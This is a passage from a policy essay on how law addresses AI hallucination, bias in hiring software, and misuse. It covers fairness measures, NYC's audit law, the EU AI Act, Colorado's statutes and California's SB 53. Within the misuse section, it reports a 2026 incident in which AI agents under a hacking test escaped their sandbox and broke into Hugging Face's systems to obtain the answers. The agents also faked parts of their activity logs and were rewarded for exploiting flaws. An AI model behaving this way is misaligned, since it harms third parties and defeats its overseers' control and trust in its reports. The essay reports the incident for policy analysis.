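The law probably had little effect on the progress on abstention. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions in 2025. No European regulator had ruled on ChatGPT's accuracy by then, and none has since. In the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Anthropic reported a net score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, and Artificial Analysis ranks models the same way. No court or regulator had ordered either to use this kind of score. ChatGPT's web search, which ended the false story about Holmen, was introduced before the complaint.

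Timing alone cannot rule out that fear of future liability influenced developers. Customers may also have passed legal pressure on to them. Artificial Analysis now runs a test of legal work, built with the legal AI company Harvey, in which a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, however good the rest is. Law firms that fear sanctions have a reason to want such a test, but good lawyers would want one even without that threat.

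The law most clearly affects who pays for a hallucination and who has to check for one. Moffatt received compensation, and lawyers know that a court will not accept "the chatbot told me" as an excuse. Many lawyers probably check more carefully now, but the available evidence comes from cases in which someone failed to check.

Researchers could get better evidence by drawing a random sample of court filings from each year since 2022 and looking up every citation. If the share of filings with invented cases fell among lawyers who use AI as sanctions became more common, that would support the view that penalties make users check. For models, researchers could compare answers about obscure people with answers about equally obscure buildings or companies, because the GDPR protects only the people. If its accuracy principle has influenced developers, their models should abstain more often, or be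 wrong less often, about a private person's birthday than about the opening date of a minor railway station.

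## Bias: whether law can choose between conflicting measures of fairness

People disagree about what makes a decision unbiased, because there are several reasonable measures of fairness and a system usually cannot satisfy them all. Better engineering does not remove this conflict, so somebody has to decide which measure matters most. An elected legislature has a better claim to make that decision than a software team. Law could therefore add a great deal to what research can do about bias, but only if lawmakers make the decision.

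### Three measures that cannot all hold

Suppose an employer uses software to recommend applicants for interview, and 2,000 people apply from each of two groups. In group A, 1,000 applicants could do the job. In group B, 400 could. The software recommends 875 people from group A, of whom 700 could do the job, and 350 people from group B, of whom 280 could. Here is how it does on three common measures:

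- Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, means recommending the same share of each group. The software recommends 43.75% of group A and 17.5% of group B, so it fails.
- Equal predictive value means that a recommendation is equally reliable for both groups. It is right 80% of the time for each, so the software passes.
- Equal error rates means that the software makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. It misses 30% of the qualified people in each group, which is equal. But it recommends 17.5% of the unqualified people in group A and only 4.4% of those in group B, so it fails.

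The developer cannot tune away this last difference without giving something else up. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in 2017, in a paper on software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. For any group of people,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the software recommends.
- p is the base rate, the share of the group that is qualified.
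- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of recommended people who are qualified.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of qualified people whom the software fails to recommend.

The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN are qualified, and the software recommends a share 1 − FNR of them. For each qualified person it recommends, it also recommends (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people, or one for every four qualified people when PPV is 0.8. Dividing the number of unqualified people recommended by the total number of unqualified people, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate. Because this is only arithmetic, it also applies to human recruiters.

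In the example, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.3 for both groups, so the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.7. Group A has a base rate of 0.5, which makes the first factor 1 and the false positive rate 17.5%. Group B has a base rate of 0.2, which makes the first factor 0.25 and the false positive rate 4.4%. The false positive rates could match if the base rates were equal or if the software never recommended an unqualified person. Software that made no mistakes would still recommend 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it would fail the test of equal selection rates.

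Each way of closing the gap creates another problem. Raising group B's false positive rate to 17.5% while still finding 70% of its qualified applicants would mean recommending 280 unqualified people alongside the 280 qualified ones, so only half the recommendations would be correct. Lowering group A's rate to 4.4% while keeping 80% of its recommendations correct would mean missing 82.5% of the group's qualified applicants. Selecting from group B at group A's rate would mean recommending 875 people from a group with only 400 qualified applicants.

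An employer will probably care most that recommendations are reliable. A qualified applicant cares about not being overlooked, and people long excluded from a trade may care about how many of them get an interview. The stakes also depend on what the program is used for. If the same figures came from a program that predicts reoffending, people in group A who would not reoffend would be four times as likely as their counterparts in group B to be wrongly labelled dangerous.

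The base rates can be disputed too. Software learns who is "qualified" from records such as managers' past ratings. If managers underrated people in group B, more than 400 people in that group could do the job, and the software would seem accurate partly because it reproduced the managers' prejudice. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), a study of fairness and the EU AI Act, cites research that separates biased training data from real differences between groups. Better records would help with biased data, but they would not settle what to do about real differences.

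Meding also warns of "fairness hacking", in which a company picks whichever measure its system passes. The employer in the example could truthfully advertise that its software is equally reliable for both groups. A law that specified the measure would prevent this. Researchers can work out the drawbacks of each measure and who would be worse off under it, but they can't determine mathematically who ought to be worse off.

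### New York City's ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, comes closest to naming a measure of fairness. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, reports that the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software when the law took effect in July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, a summary of the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

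The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. For group B above, the ratio is 17.5 / 43.75 = 0.40. Federal guidelines on employment tests have used the same comparison since 1978. Under their four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

So the city chose a measure of fairness, selection rates, and there is a good practical reason for this choice. An auditor can calculate a selection rate from a list of applicants and outcomes, whereas a false negative rate depends on how many rejected applicants could have done the job, which employers rarely find out.

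However, the city's law does not require any particular audit result, so an employer with a ratio of 0.40 can publish it and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Other discrimination law still applies. Under that law, an employer with a low ratio has traditionally had to show that the selection method is related to the job, and the applicant may answer that a less discriminatory method would serve as well. New York's audit includes neither step, so it can be completed without anyone considering whether the rejected applicants were qualified.

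The ratio can also hide differences in selection rates, which it is supposed to show. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from different jobs and even different employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. One employer selects 40 men and 20 women, and the other selects 20 men and 40 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but in the merged data both sexes have a selection rate of 30% and the ratio is 1.0. The paper recommends calculating the ratio for each position, as existing employment standards do.

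Software that scores applicants instead of giving a yes or no creates another gap. The city's rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of each group does, the ratio is 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% and all of them belong to group A. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper from the auditing firm Holistic AI, used theoretical examples to test the measures the city was then proposing for scores, and found that the measures underestimated bias. The firm had a commercial interest in how the city wrote its rules, but anyone can check its calculations.

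### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked what 391 employers had posted. They found that 18 employers (about 5%) had posted audit reports and 13 (about 3%) had posted notices to candidates.

Not all of that 95% necessarily broke the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. For example, a tool is covered if its score gets 40% of the weight and an interview and references get 30% each. If the employer cuts the score to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, the tool is no longer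 covered, although its score may still determine who gets the job.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one hiding a violation. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply to it, so the published ratios are probably better than the unpublished ones. Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, adds in its summary, *New Research*, that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use what employers do post.

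The city did little to check compliance. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and reported in December 2025. They interviewed officials, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and repeated some of the city's reviews. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring software never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

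The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. The department rarely looked for employers that had not published an audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that it fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations. But it declined to investigate why it gets so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Its reassurance is hard to accept, because an agency that waits for complaints will see little evidence of violations, however common they are, if most complaints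 fail to reach it.

Better enforcement, some of which the city has promised, would produce more audits and more accurate ones. But an employer that complied fully would still only have to publish a ratio.

### Europe regulates the data

The EU AI Act has the reverse combination. It gives providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, binding duties on bias, but it neither defines bias nor names a measure. In the text adopted in 2024, Meding identifies Articles 9, 10 and 15 as the main provisions on discrimination, and also discusses Article 11 because it is related to them:

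- Article 9 requires providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, one of which is the right to non-discrimination.
- Article 10 requires them to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate measures against any they find. It also lets them process some sensitive personal data for this purpose.
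- Article 11 requires technical documentation, which must include the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts.
- Article 15 requires them to limit feedback loops in systems that go on learning after sale, so that biased outputs do not become the next round of training data.

The main duty, in Article 10, concerns a system's input data, while most fairness measures concern its decisions. Meding therefore doubts that researchers' usual measures apply directly, and notes that methods for finding and removing bias in input data are less developed. Clean data would not settle the conflict between measures. In the hiring example, the false positive rates would still differ by a factor of four even if every record were accurate and complete. Examining the data can also miss bias that comes from the designers' choices, such as what the system should predict.

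Outcomes fall mostly under older law. EU directives prohibit direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin, intentionally or not. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. A rejected applicant from group B could bring a claim of indirect discrimination. The employer would answer that its software finds qualified people equally well in both groups, and the court would have to decide whether that justifies the disadvantage for this job.

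That is a choice between fairness measures, but the court makes it one case at a time. Meding describes fundamental rights as neither absolute nor quantifiable, so a fixed ratio would fit EU law badly. A judge can consider things a ratio doesn't measure, such as whether the managers' ratings were a sound basis for the software. But an engineer needs to set the threshold before the software goes on sale, years before any judgment. Meding thinks the two bodies of law could complement each other, with the Act regulating products in advance and non-discrimination law protecting individuals afterwards. A provider's tests may not be enough, though, because the provider does not always know where customers will use the system.

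The Act leaves the detail to the European standards organisations, whose work on it is running late. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, object that this passes difficult questions of value to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. The committees might write standards that are too vague to guide anyone, or too rigid for the variety of systems and societies they have to cover. They arguably lack the legitimacy to settle the contested questions themselves, and there may be no consensus among interested parties for them to adopt. Davis and Schmidt add that two technical documents on data and bias that the committee had already approved avoid these questions. In January 2025 the Commission responded to such concerns with a draft instruction to gather expertise on fundamental rights.

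The most important standard here is the draft prEN 18283. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, it covers bias from design choices as well as bias in data, so it is broader than Article 10. But the bias it covers includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the requirements follow that wording, the companies that build and use a system will largely decide which differences count as bias, and they will be able to engage in fairness hacking while fully complying with the standard. The requirements could still be stricter than the scope description. For example, they could make companies report all three of the measures above, which would leave the choice open but at least let a buyer or a court see what the company had given up.

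### Colorado's law changed before it began

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. It did not name a fairness measure either, but it gave developers and the companies using their systems a duty of care to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that supports such laws, lists the other main requirements: risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the state's attorney general.

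None of this took effect. Attempts to amend the law failed in 2025. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn it, and later that month the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Within two weeks the legislature passed a replacement, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate (Colorado General Assembly, 2026, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The governor signed it on 14 May, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

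The federal government's constitutional argument raises the conflict between fairness measures. The government objects that Colorado would make companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a rule that treats everyone alike. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* quotes its claim that this forces developers to "expressly use demographic characteristics", and so to discriminate. In the hiring example, a developer who applies one threshold to everybody gets an impact ratio of 0.40. Lowering the threshold for group B alone would raise the ratio, but it would treat equally qualified people differently because of their group.

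The argument is strong against separate thresholds and much weaker against other remedies. Suppose the software marks people down for gaps in employment, which affects more women than men and is a poor guide to who can do the job. The developer can drop that criterion for everyone. No applicant's sex then affects her score, although the developer needed data on sex to discover the problem. Europe's Article 10 explicitly permits using sensitive data this way. Colorado repealed its law before any court decided whether the US Constitution also permits it, and EPIC expects that the repeal may make some or all of the claims moot.

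The White House's 2022 blueprint made protection from algorithmic discrimination one of its principles. Less than four years later, the Justice Department described a state's attempt to prevent such discrimination as "woke DEI ideology" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion), although the mathematics of fairness had not changed. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal against state AI laws singled out Colorado's law in July, after the state had already repealed it. The repeal can't be credited to the federal government alone, since state politicians had been trying to amend the law for a year and almost all of them voted for the new one.

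The replacement mostly regulates procedure. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company must tell people that it uses automated technology in a decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the technology played. The person can ask the company to correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the result, and look at the underlying evidence without simply deferring to the software.

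A rejected applicant from group B could use these rights to correct a wrong date in her employment history, but not her score, because the law exempts scores and predictions from correction. She could not use them to learn that the software had recommended 43.75% of group A and 17.5% of her own group, because disparate impact is a pattern across many people and cannot be seen in one person's file.

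The state's existing laws again govern discrimination itself, and she can still sue under them. The new act adds to them by dividing fault between the developer and the company using the software, and by voiding most contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. A vendor that might have left all the risk with its customers now has a reason to test for discrimination before it sells. The act also says that complying with its notice rules is no defence to a discrimination claim.

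Its own rules may have little force at first. Only the attorney general can enforce them, generally after giving a company 60 days to fix a violation, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a post for the first year. Draft rules came out in October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber objects that the promise is not binding and wants at least another year.

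California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that businesses must generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. Some hiring tools are exempt if they work as intended "without unlawfully discriminating". The exemption gives employers a reason to test their tools, but it again relies on other law to define discrimination.

### What applicants gained and what a ratio leaves out

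New York's law shows that a legislature can pick a measure of fairness. Legislation can also give people things that fairness research could not. The New York law has made some employers publish figures that few would have volunteered, and other researchers could criticize its calculation only because the city had written it down. It also gave applicants somewhere to complain, though for the first two years most complaints would have been misdirected. In Colorado, people rejected by a program will soon have a right to an explanation and often to a review of the decision.

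The main loss is that people can come to treat one ratio as the whole problem. Selbst and colleagues warned in 2019 against treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness, and the impact ratio is narrow even for a mathematical definition. Software can fail on this measure despite being equally reliable for both groups, or pass by picking the right number of people from group B at random. An employer can therefore improve its ratio without getting better at recognising qualified people from group B.

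Audits of selection rates miss some kinds of bias. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that regulation targets particular uses, such as hiring, while research on bias also covers harms like stereotyping in everyday exchanges. In the police example from Relins and Birks, a model calls one group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed", which would produce no selection rate to audit. Colorado's law generally excludes tools that only summarise information for a human to review, provided they do not produce a score, ranking or similar inference that influences the decision. An employer could therefore use a language model to summarise every interview, even in slanted wording, without having to notify anyone. As more employers use general-purpose models this way, laws written for scoring software will probably cover a smaller share of the problem.

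Discrimination law already offers a better model than a ratio alone. When selection rates differ widely, the employer must justify its method, and that justification involves error rates, the quality of the records and possible alternatives. The law settles what triggers an inquiry, who must give reasons and to whom, without choosing one measure of fairness for every case. A legislature can decide these things even when statisticians cannot rank the measures. New York could move much closer to this model by requiring a ratio for each job and a written justification whenever the ratio falls below 0.8. The approach depends on political support, however, and the federal government now disputes whether companies should have to prevent unintended gaps at all.

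No one yet knows whether New York's audits have made hiring fairer. Because the audits are annual, researchers could follow the same tools from 2023 onwards and compare the published ratios with the results of an independent test. In that test, they would send employers matched applications that differ only in signs of sex or ethnicity. If the ratios rise and the matched applicants also get more equal treatment, publication is working. If only the ratios rise, employers or vendors are improving the published figures without making hiring fairer. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which could collect some of this evidence. To be useful, the study would have to include employers that have never posted an audit.

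## Misuse: whether law can require safeguards that are not yet reliable

A law could order AI developers to stop people from using their models to commit fraud, break into computers or build weapons. No developer could fully obey it, because nobody yet knows how to build a safeguard that always works. Lawmakers have therefore mostly required things developers can do, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting when something goes wrong. Supporters think this is sensible because no law could have guaranteed safety anyway, and the information will help lawmakers write better rules. But this approach is only worthwhile if the information is new and reaches people who can use it.

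### One email, two senders

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2024 Normal Tech essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, argues that misuse is hard to fix technically because most questions about it have no answer until someone specifies who is using the model and for what. For example, a phishing email that mentions a deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment reads like an ordinary email. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to.

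Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for such an email, and 1,000 of them are fraudsters. If the fraudsters word their requests like everyone else, a model that refuses 90% of them must also refuse about 90% of the other 999,000 people. Better training cannot help the model tell the two groups apart, because nothing in their requests distinguishes them. The same problem arises in security work, where a hospital's technicians and an extortionist both want to know where the hospital's software is weak, and the same answer helps both.

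Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to biology and propaganda. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general biology, so to guarantee that a model never helps, developers would have to make it refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context herself.

They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should always refuse to make them. They first listed intimate images of adults without consent as another exception, then withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. Many developers avoid the problem by refusing to generate any nudity. Legitimate users lose fairly little from this, whereas a refusal to write any emails would make a chatbot nearly useless.

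They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also think a company can catch misuse more easily by reviewing accounts than by judging single requests. One request for an urgent email is no evidence of misuse, but 500 requests from one account, each for an email to a different company's payroll office, are strong evidence.

### What an imperfect safeguard is worth

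*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of these points but rejects the general rule. It argues that developers should sometimes change the model and sometimes the system around it, and that choosing well takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to expect from it.

Today's safeguards stop many casual attempts at misuse, but no developer can promise that they will stop a skilled and persistent attacker. They can still make it harder to cause harm, and how much that helps depends on which attackers give up.

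Suppose 90 amateurs would each steal $1,000 with a model's help and 10 professionals would each steal $100,000. A safeguard that deters every amateur and no professional stops 90% of the thieves but only about 8% of the losses. The same safeguard would be much more useful against a weapon that experts could already build without AI and amateurs could not, because the model would help amateurs most.

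Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay has held up only in part. It cited work that found little marginal risk from open models in cybersecurity, at least for finding software flaws automatically. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have since found and exploited previously unknown flaws. That makes it more valuable to keep the most capable models away from attackers, but it also makes those models more useful to defenders, and there is still no way for a model to distinguish an attacker's request from a defender's.

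A law that required no safeguards would therefore give up a real but uneven benefit. Lawmakers can require developers to make a reasonable effort, or to disclose what they do, without demanding perfection.

### From an executive order to state laws

The American federal government began by requiring disclosure. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to report how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed when testers attacked it. The order did not require the model to pass those tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

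NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, went further but had no legal force. The July 2024 and January 2025 drafts advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect its weights from theft, measure the risk of misuse, and release the model only once that risk was under control.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required safeguards by law. Developers of models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparably severe damage. They would also have had to be able to shut the model down and undergo an outside audit each year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, companies renting out large computer clusters would have had to check who their customers were. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill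 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

The EU AI Act does require safeguards, in general terms. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test the models, assess and mitigate their risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. These duties began in August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later.

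The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept and may go ahead with a model only if its safeguards keep the risk within that limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

California tried again with SB 53, which came into force in January 2026 and relies mainly on transparency. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach and start in January 2027.

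| Measure | Must the safeguards work? | What must developers publish or report? | Outside audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | No | Training, security and test results, to the government | No |
| NIST AI 800-1 (drafts, 2024 and 2025) | Advised, not required | Advised, not required | No |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes, to a standard of reasonable care | A safety plan and incident reports | Yes, every year |
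| EU AI Act (duties from 2025) | Yes, developers must mitigate systemic risks | Serious incidents, to the authorities | No, but developers must test |
| EU Code of Practice (2025, voluntary) | Yes, risk must stay within the company's stated limit | A safety framework and a report on each model, to the Commission | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 (2026) | Only as far as the company's own plan promises | A safety plan, a report on each new frontier model, and incident reports | No |
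| New York RAISE Act (2027) | Much as in SB 53 | A safety plan, and incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (2027) | Much as in SB 53 | A safety plan and incident reports | Yes, every year from 2028 |

The EU's duty to mitigate shows that a law can require safeguards before anyone has perfected them. The safeguards need not stop every attacker, and the standard for adequacy can rise as methods improve. That answers much of the objection from Guha and colleagues about duties nobody can meet. The drawback is that a developer cannot be sure in advance how much mitigation is enough, and a regulator cannot judge it without knowing what the safeguards do and what other companies have achieved. Disclosure could supply that knowledge, so it matters whether the American laws are getting companies to disclose it.

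### Companies bound by their own plans

California's SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The plan must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then and how it uses outside assessors. The company may not make materially false statements about whether it follows the plan. The law also protects whistleblowers.

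The state does not say what a good plan contains, which a California State Assembly analysis calls a "light-touch approach." Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* and Singer and colleagues defend this approach as a way to gather the evidence that later rules will need, much as Casper and colleagues defended process rules.

The design gives companies a reason to promise little, because a careful developer that commits to strong safeguards can break the law by falling short, while a careless one with a vague plan can hardly break it. The law also lets a company weaken its plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Publication makes the change visible, which may embarrass the company.

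A dispute in February 2026 showed how vague wording can make it hard to tell whether a company has followed its own plan. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), an anonymous blog post and so a weak source, reported an allegation that OpenAI had released a model without following its plan. It quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who accused OpenAI of calling its criteria ambiguous when it should have admitted a breach. Whoever was right, the public plan gave outsiders something to check the company against.

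The state also does not routinely check for itself. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits address this weakness but do not begin until 2028.

### The incident nobody had to report

An incident in July 2026 tested the reporting rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack, in a closed environment with no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to find the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. No one had told them to do it, so this was a loss of control rather than misuse, but SB 53 uses the same reporting rule for both.

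Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether OpenAI had to report the breach under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which define a "critical safety incident" identically. The definition has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but it has further conditions:

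- The model must use deceptive techniques. The agents broke the rules of the test, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it. A later outside investigation found that they had faked parts of their activity logs.
- The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deceit, so this condition was arguably met.
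- The incident must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the damage was small and a long way from mass casualties.

They object that officials often cannot know whether an incident meets such conditions without the information a report would contain. In August a California emergency official told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the same office defended the outcome to Mission Local, saying that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That principle is reasonable, but it is hard to see what a reporting law is for if it misses a case like this one.

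The act's planning rules cover some very grave forms of misuse, but its incident reports will contain even less about how people misuse models in practice. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank and steals $2 billion. Under the text AGORA reproduces, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the developer probably would not have to report the theft. A fraud that costs 10,000 people $500 each is far too small to count. A company that discovered and foiled a plot to build a biological weapon would also have no clear duty to report it, because the harm never happened.

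SB 1047 had a broader definition, which would have covered incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including unauthorised use of a model and behaviour that no user had requested. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believed it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Wiener also wrote SB 53 and was running for Congress, so he had reasons to defend the failed bill, but its wording supports his claim. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate these systems.

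### Where researchers' new information came from

Researchers learned a great deal from the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what OpenAI found in its own investigation. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use did not work, and some were rewarded for it. One agent exploited a flaw to reach the program it was meant to recreate, copied the answer and earned a reward for completing the task. These findings are useful to researchers because they point to a cause in training and suggest what to change.

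SB 53 would not have produced it. Even when an incident qualifies, California's reporting form only has to include the date, the reason the incident counts, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Researchers outside the government will see only an annual summary without company names, and the first is not due until after 1 January 2027.

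OpenAI chose both to publish its findings and how much others could examine. According to Mission Local, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research could study only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed something irregular as early as May. The two organisations agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have come forward unprompted, since Hugging Face had announced the breach five days before OpenAI took responsibility. Legal pressure to disclose more has come from general powers of investigation. California's attorney general opened an inquiry, and Alabama's subpoenaed the company.

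Published safety plans have done somewhat better than incident reports. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security. When a company has publicly defined a threshold, outsiders can examine what such an announcement means. But the large developers were already publishing safety plans before SB 53, as the act itself acknowledges, so the law's main addition is the duty to comply with them.

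SB 53 has produced a kind of information that probably did not exist before. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These models matter because they can be more capable and less restricted than anything on sale, as the July breach showed. But only officials with a specific need may read the summaries, and Arnold and Llerena warn that such information is of little use if it stays inside a state agency with limited authority. State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

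Arnold and Llerena propose that companies instead report events that were unexpected, showed advanced ability in a dangerous field or exposed a security failure, whether or not anyone had been hurt. This rule would have covered the July breach. Officials could demand further details, and most reports could follow a regular schedule. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessments reveal, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company gains by looking less carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a similar incentive in 2024. A developer that tests thoroughly for misuse may find dangers it cannot remove, and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. For this reason, they wanted outsiders to lead such testing.

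### Computation as a stand-in for danger

All these duties depend on a prior decision about which models they cover, and lawmakers have usually made it by counting operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each token of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

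which is just below the American line of 10^26.

A developer can estimate the count before training begins, and a threshold based on it exempts small companies, which cannot afford so much computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the count only as a first filter. The paper says regulators should use it to choose which models to examine, then decide what safeguards are appropriate by testing those models. It also says they should update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, thought policymakers had settled on 10^26 "rather arbitrarily".

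A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse measure of danger as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take 10^26 in 2025 and about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2024 model would be above the American threshold, but an equally capable model trained two years later would be well below it.

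In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. Another commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

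Anthropic had once expected otherwise. In a statement that Willison (2025) recorded in March 2025, it said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger. If lawmakers expected the same, they must have thought every leading model would soon cross 10^26.

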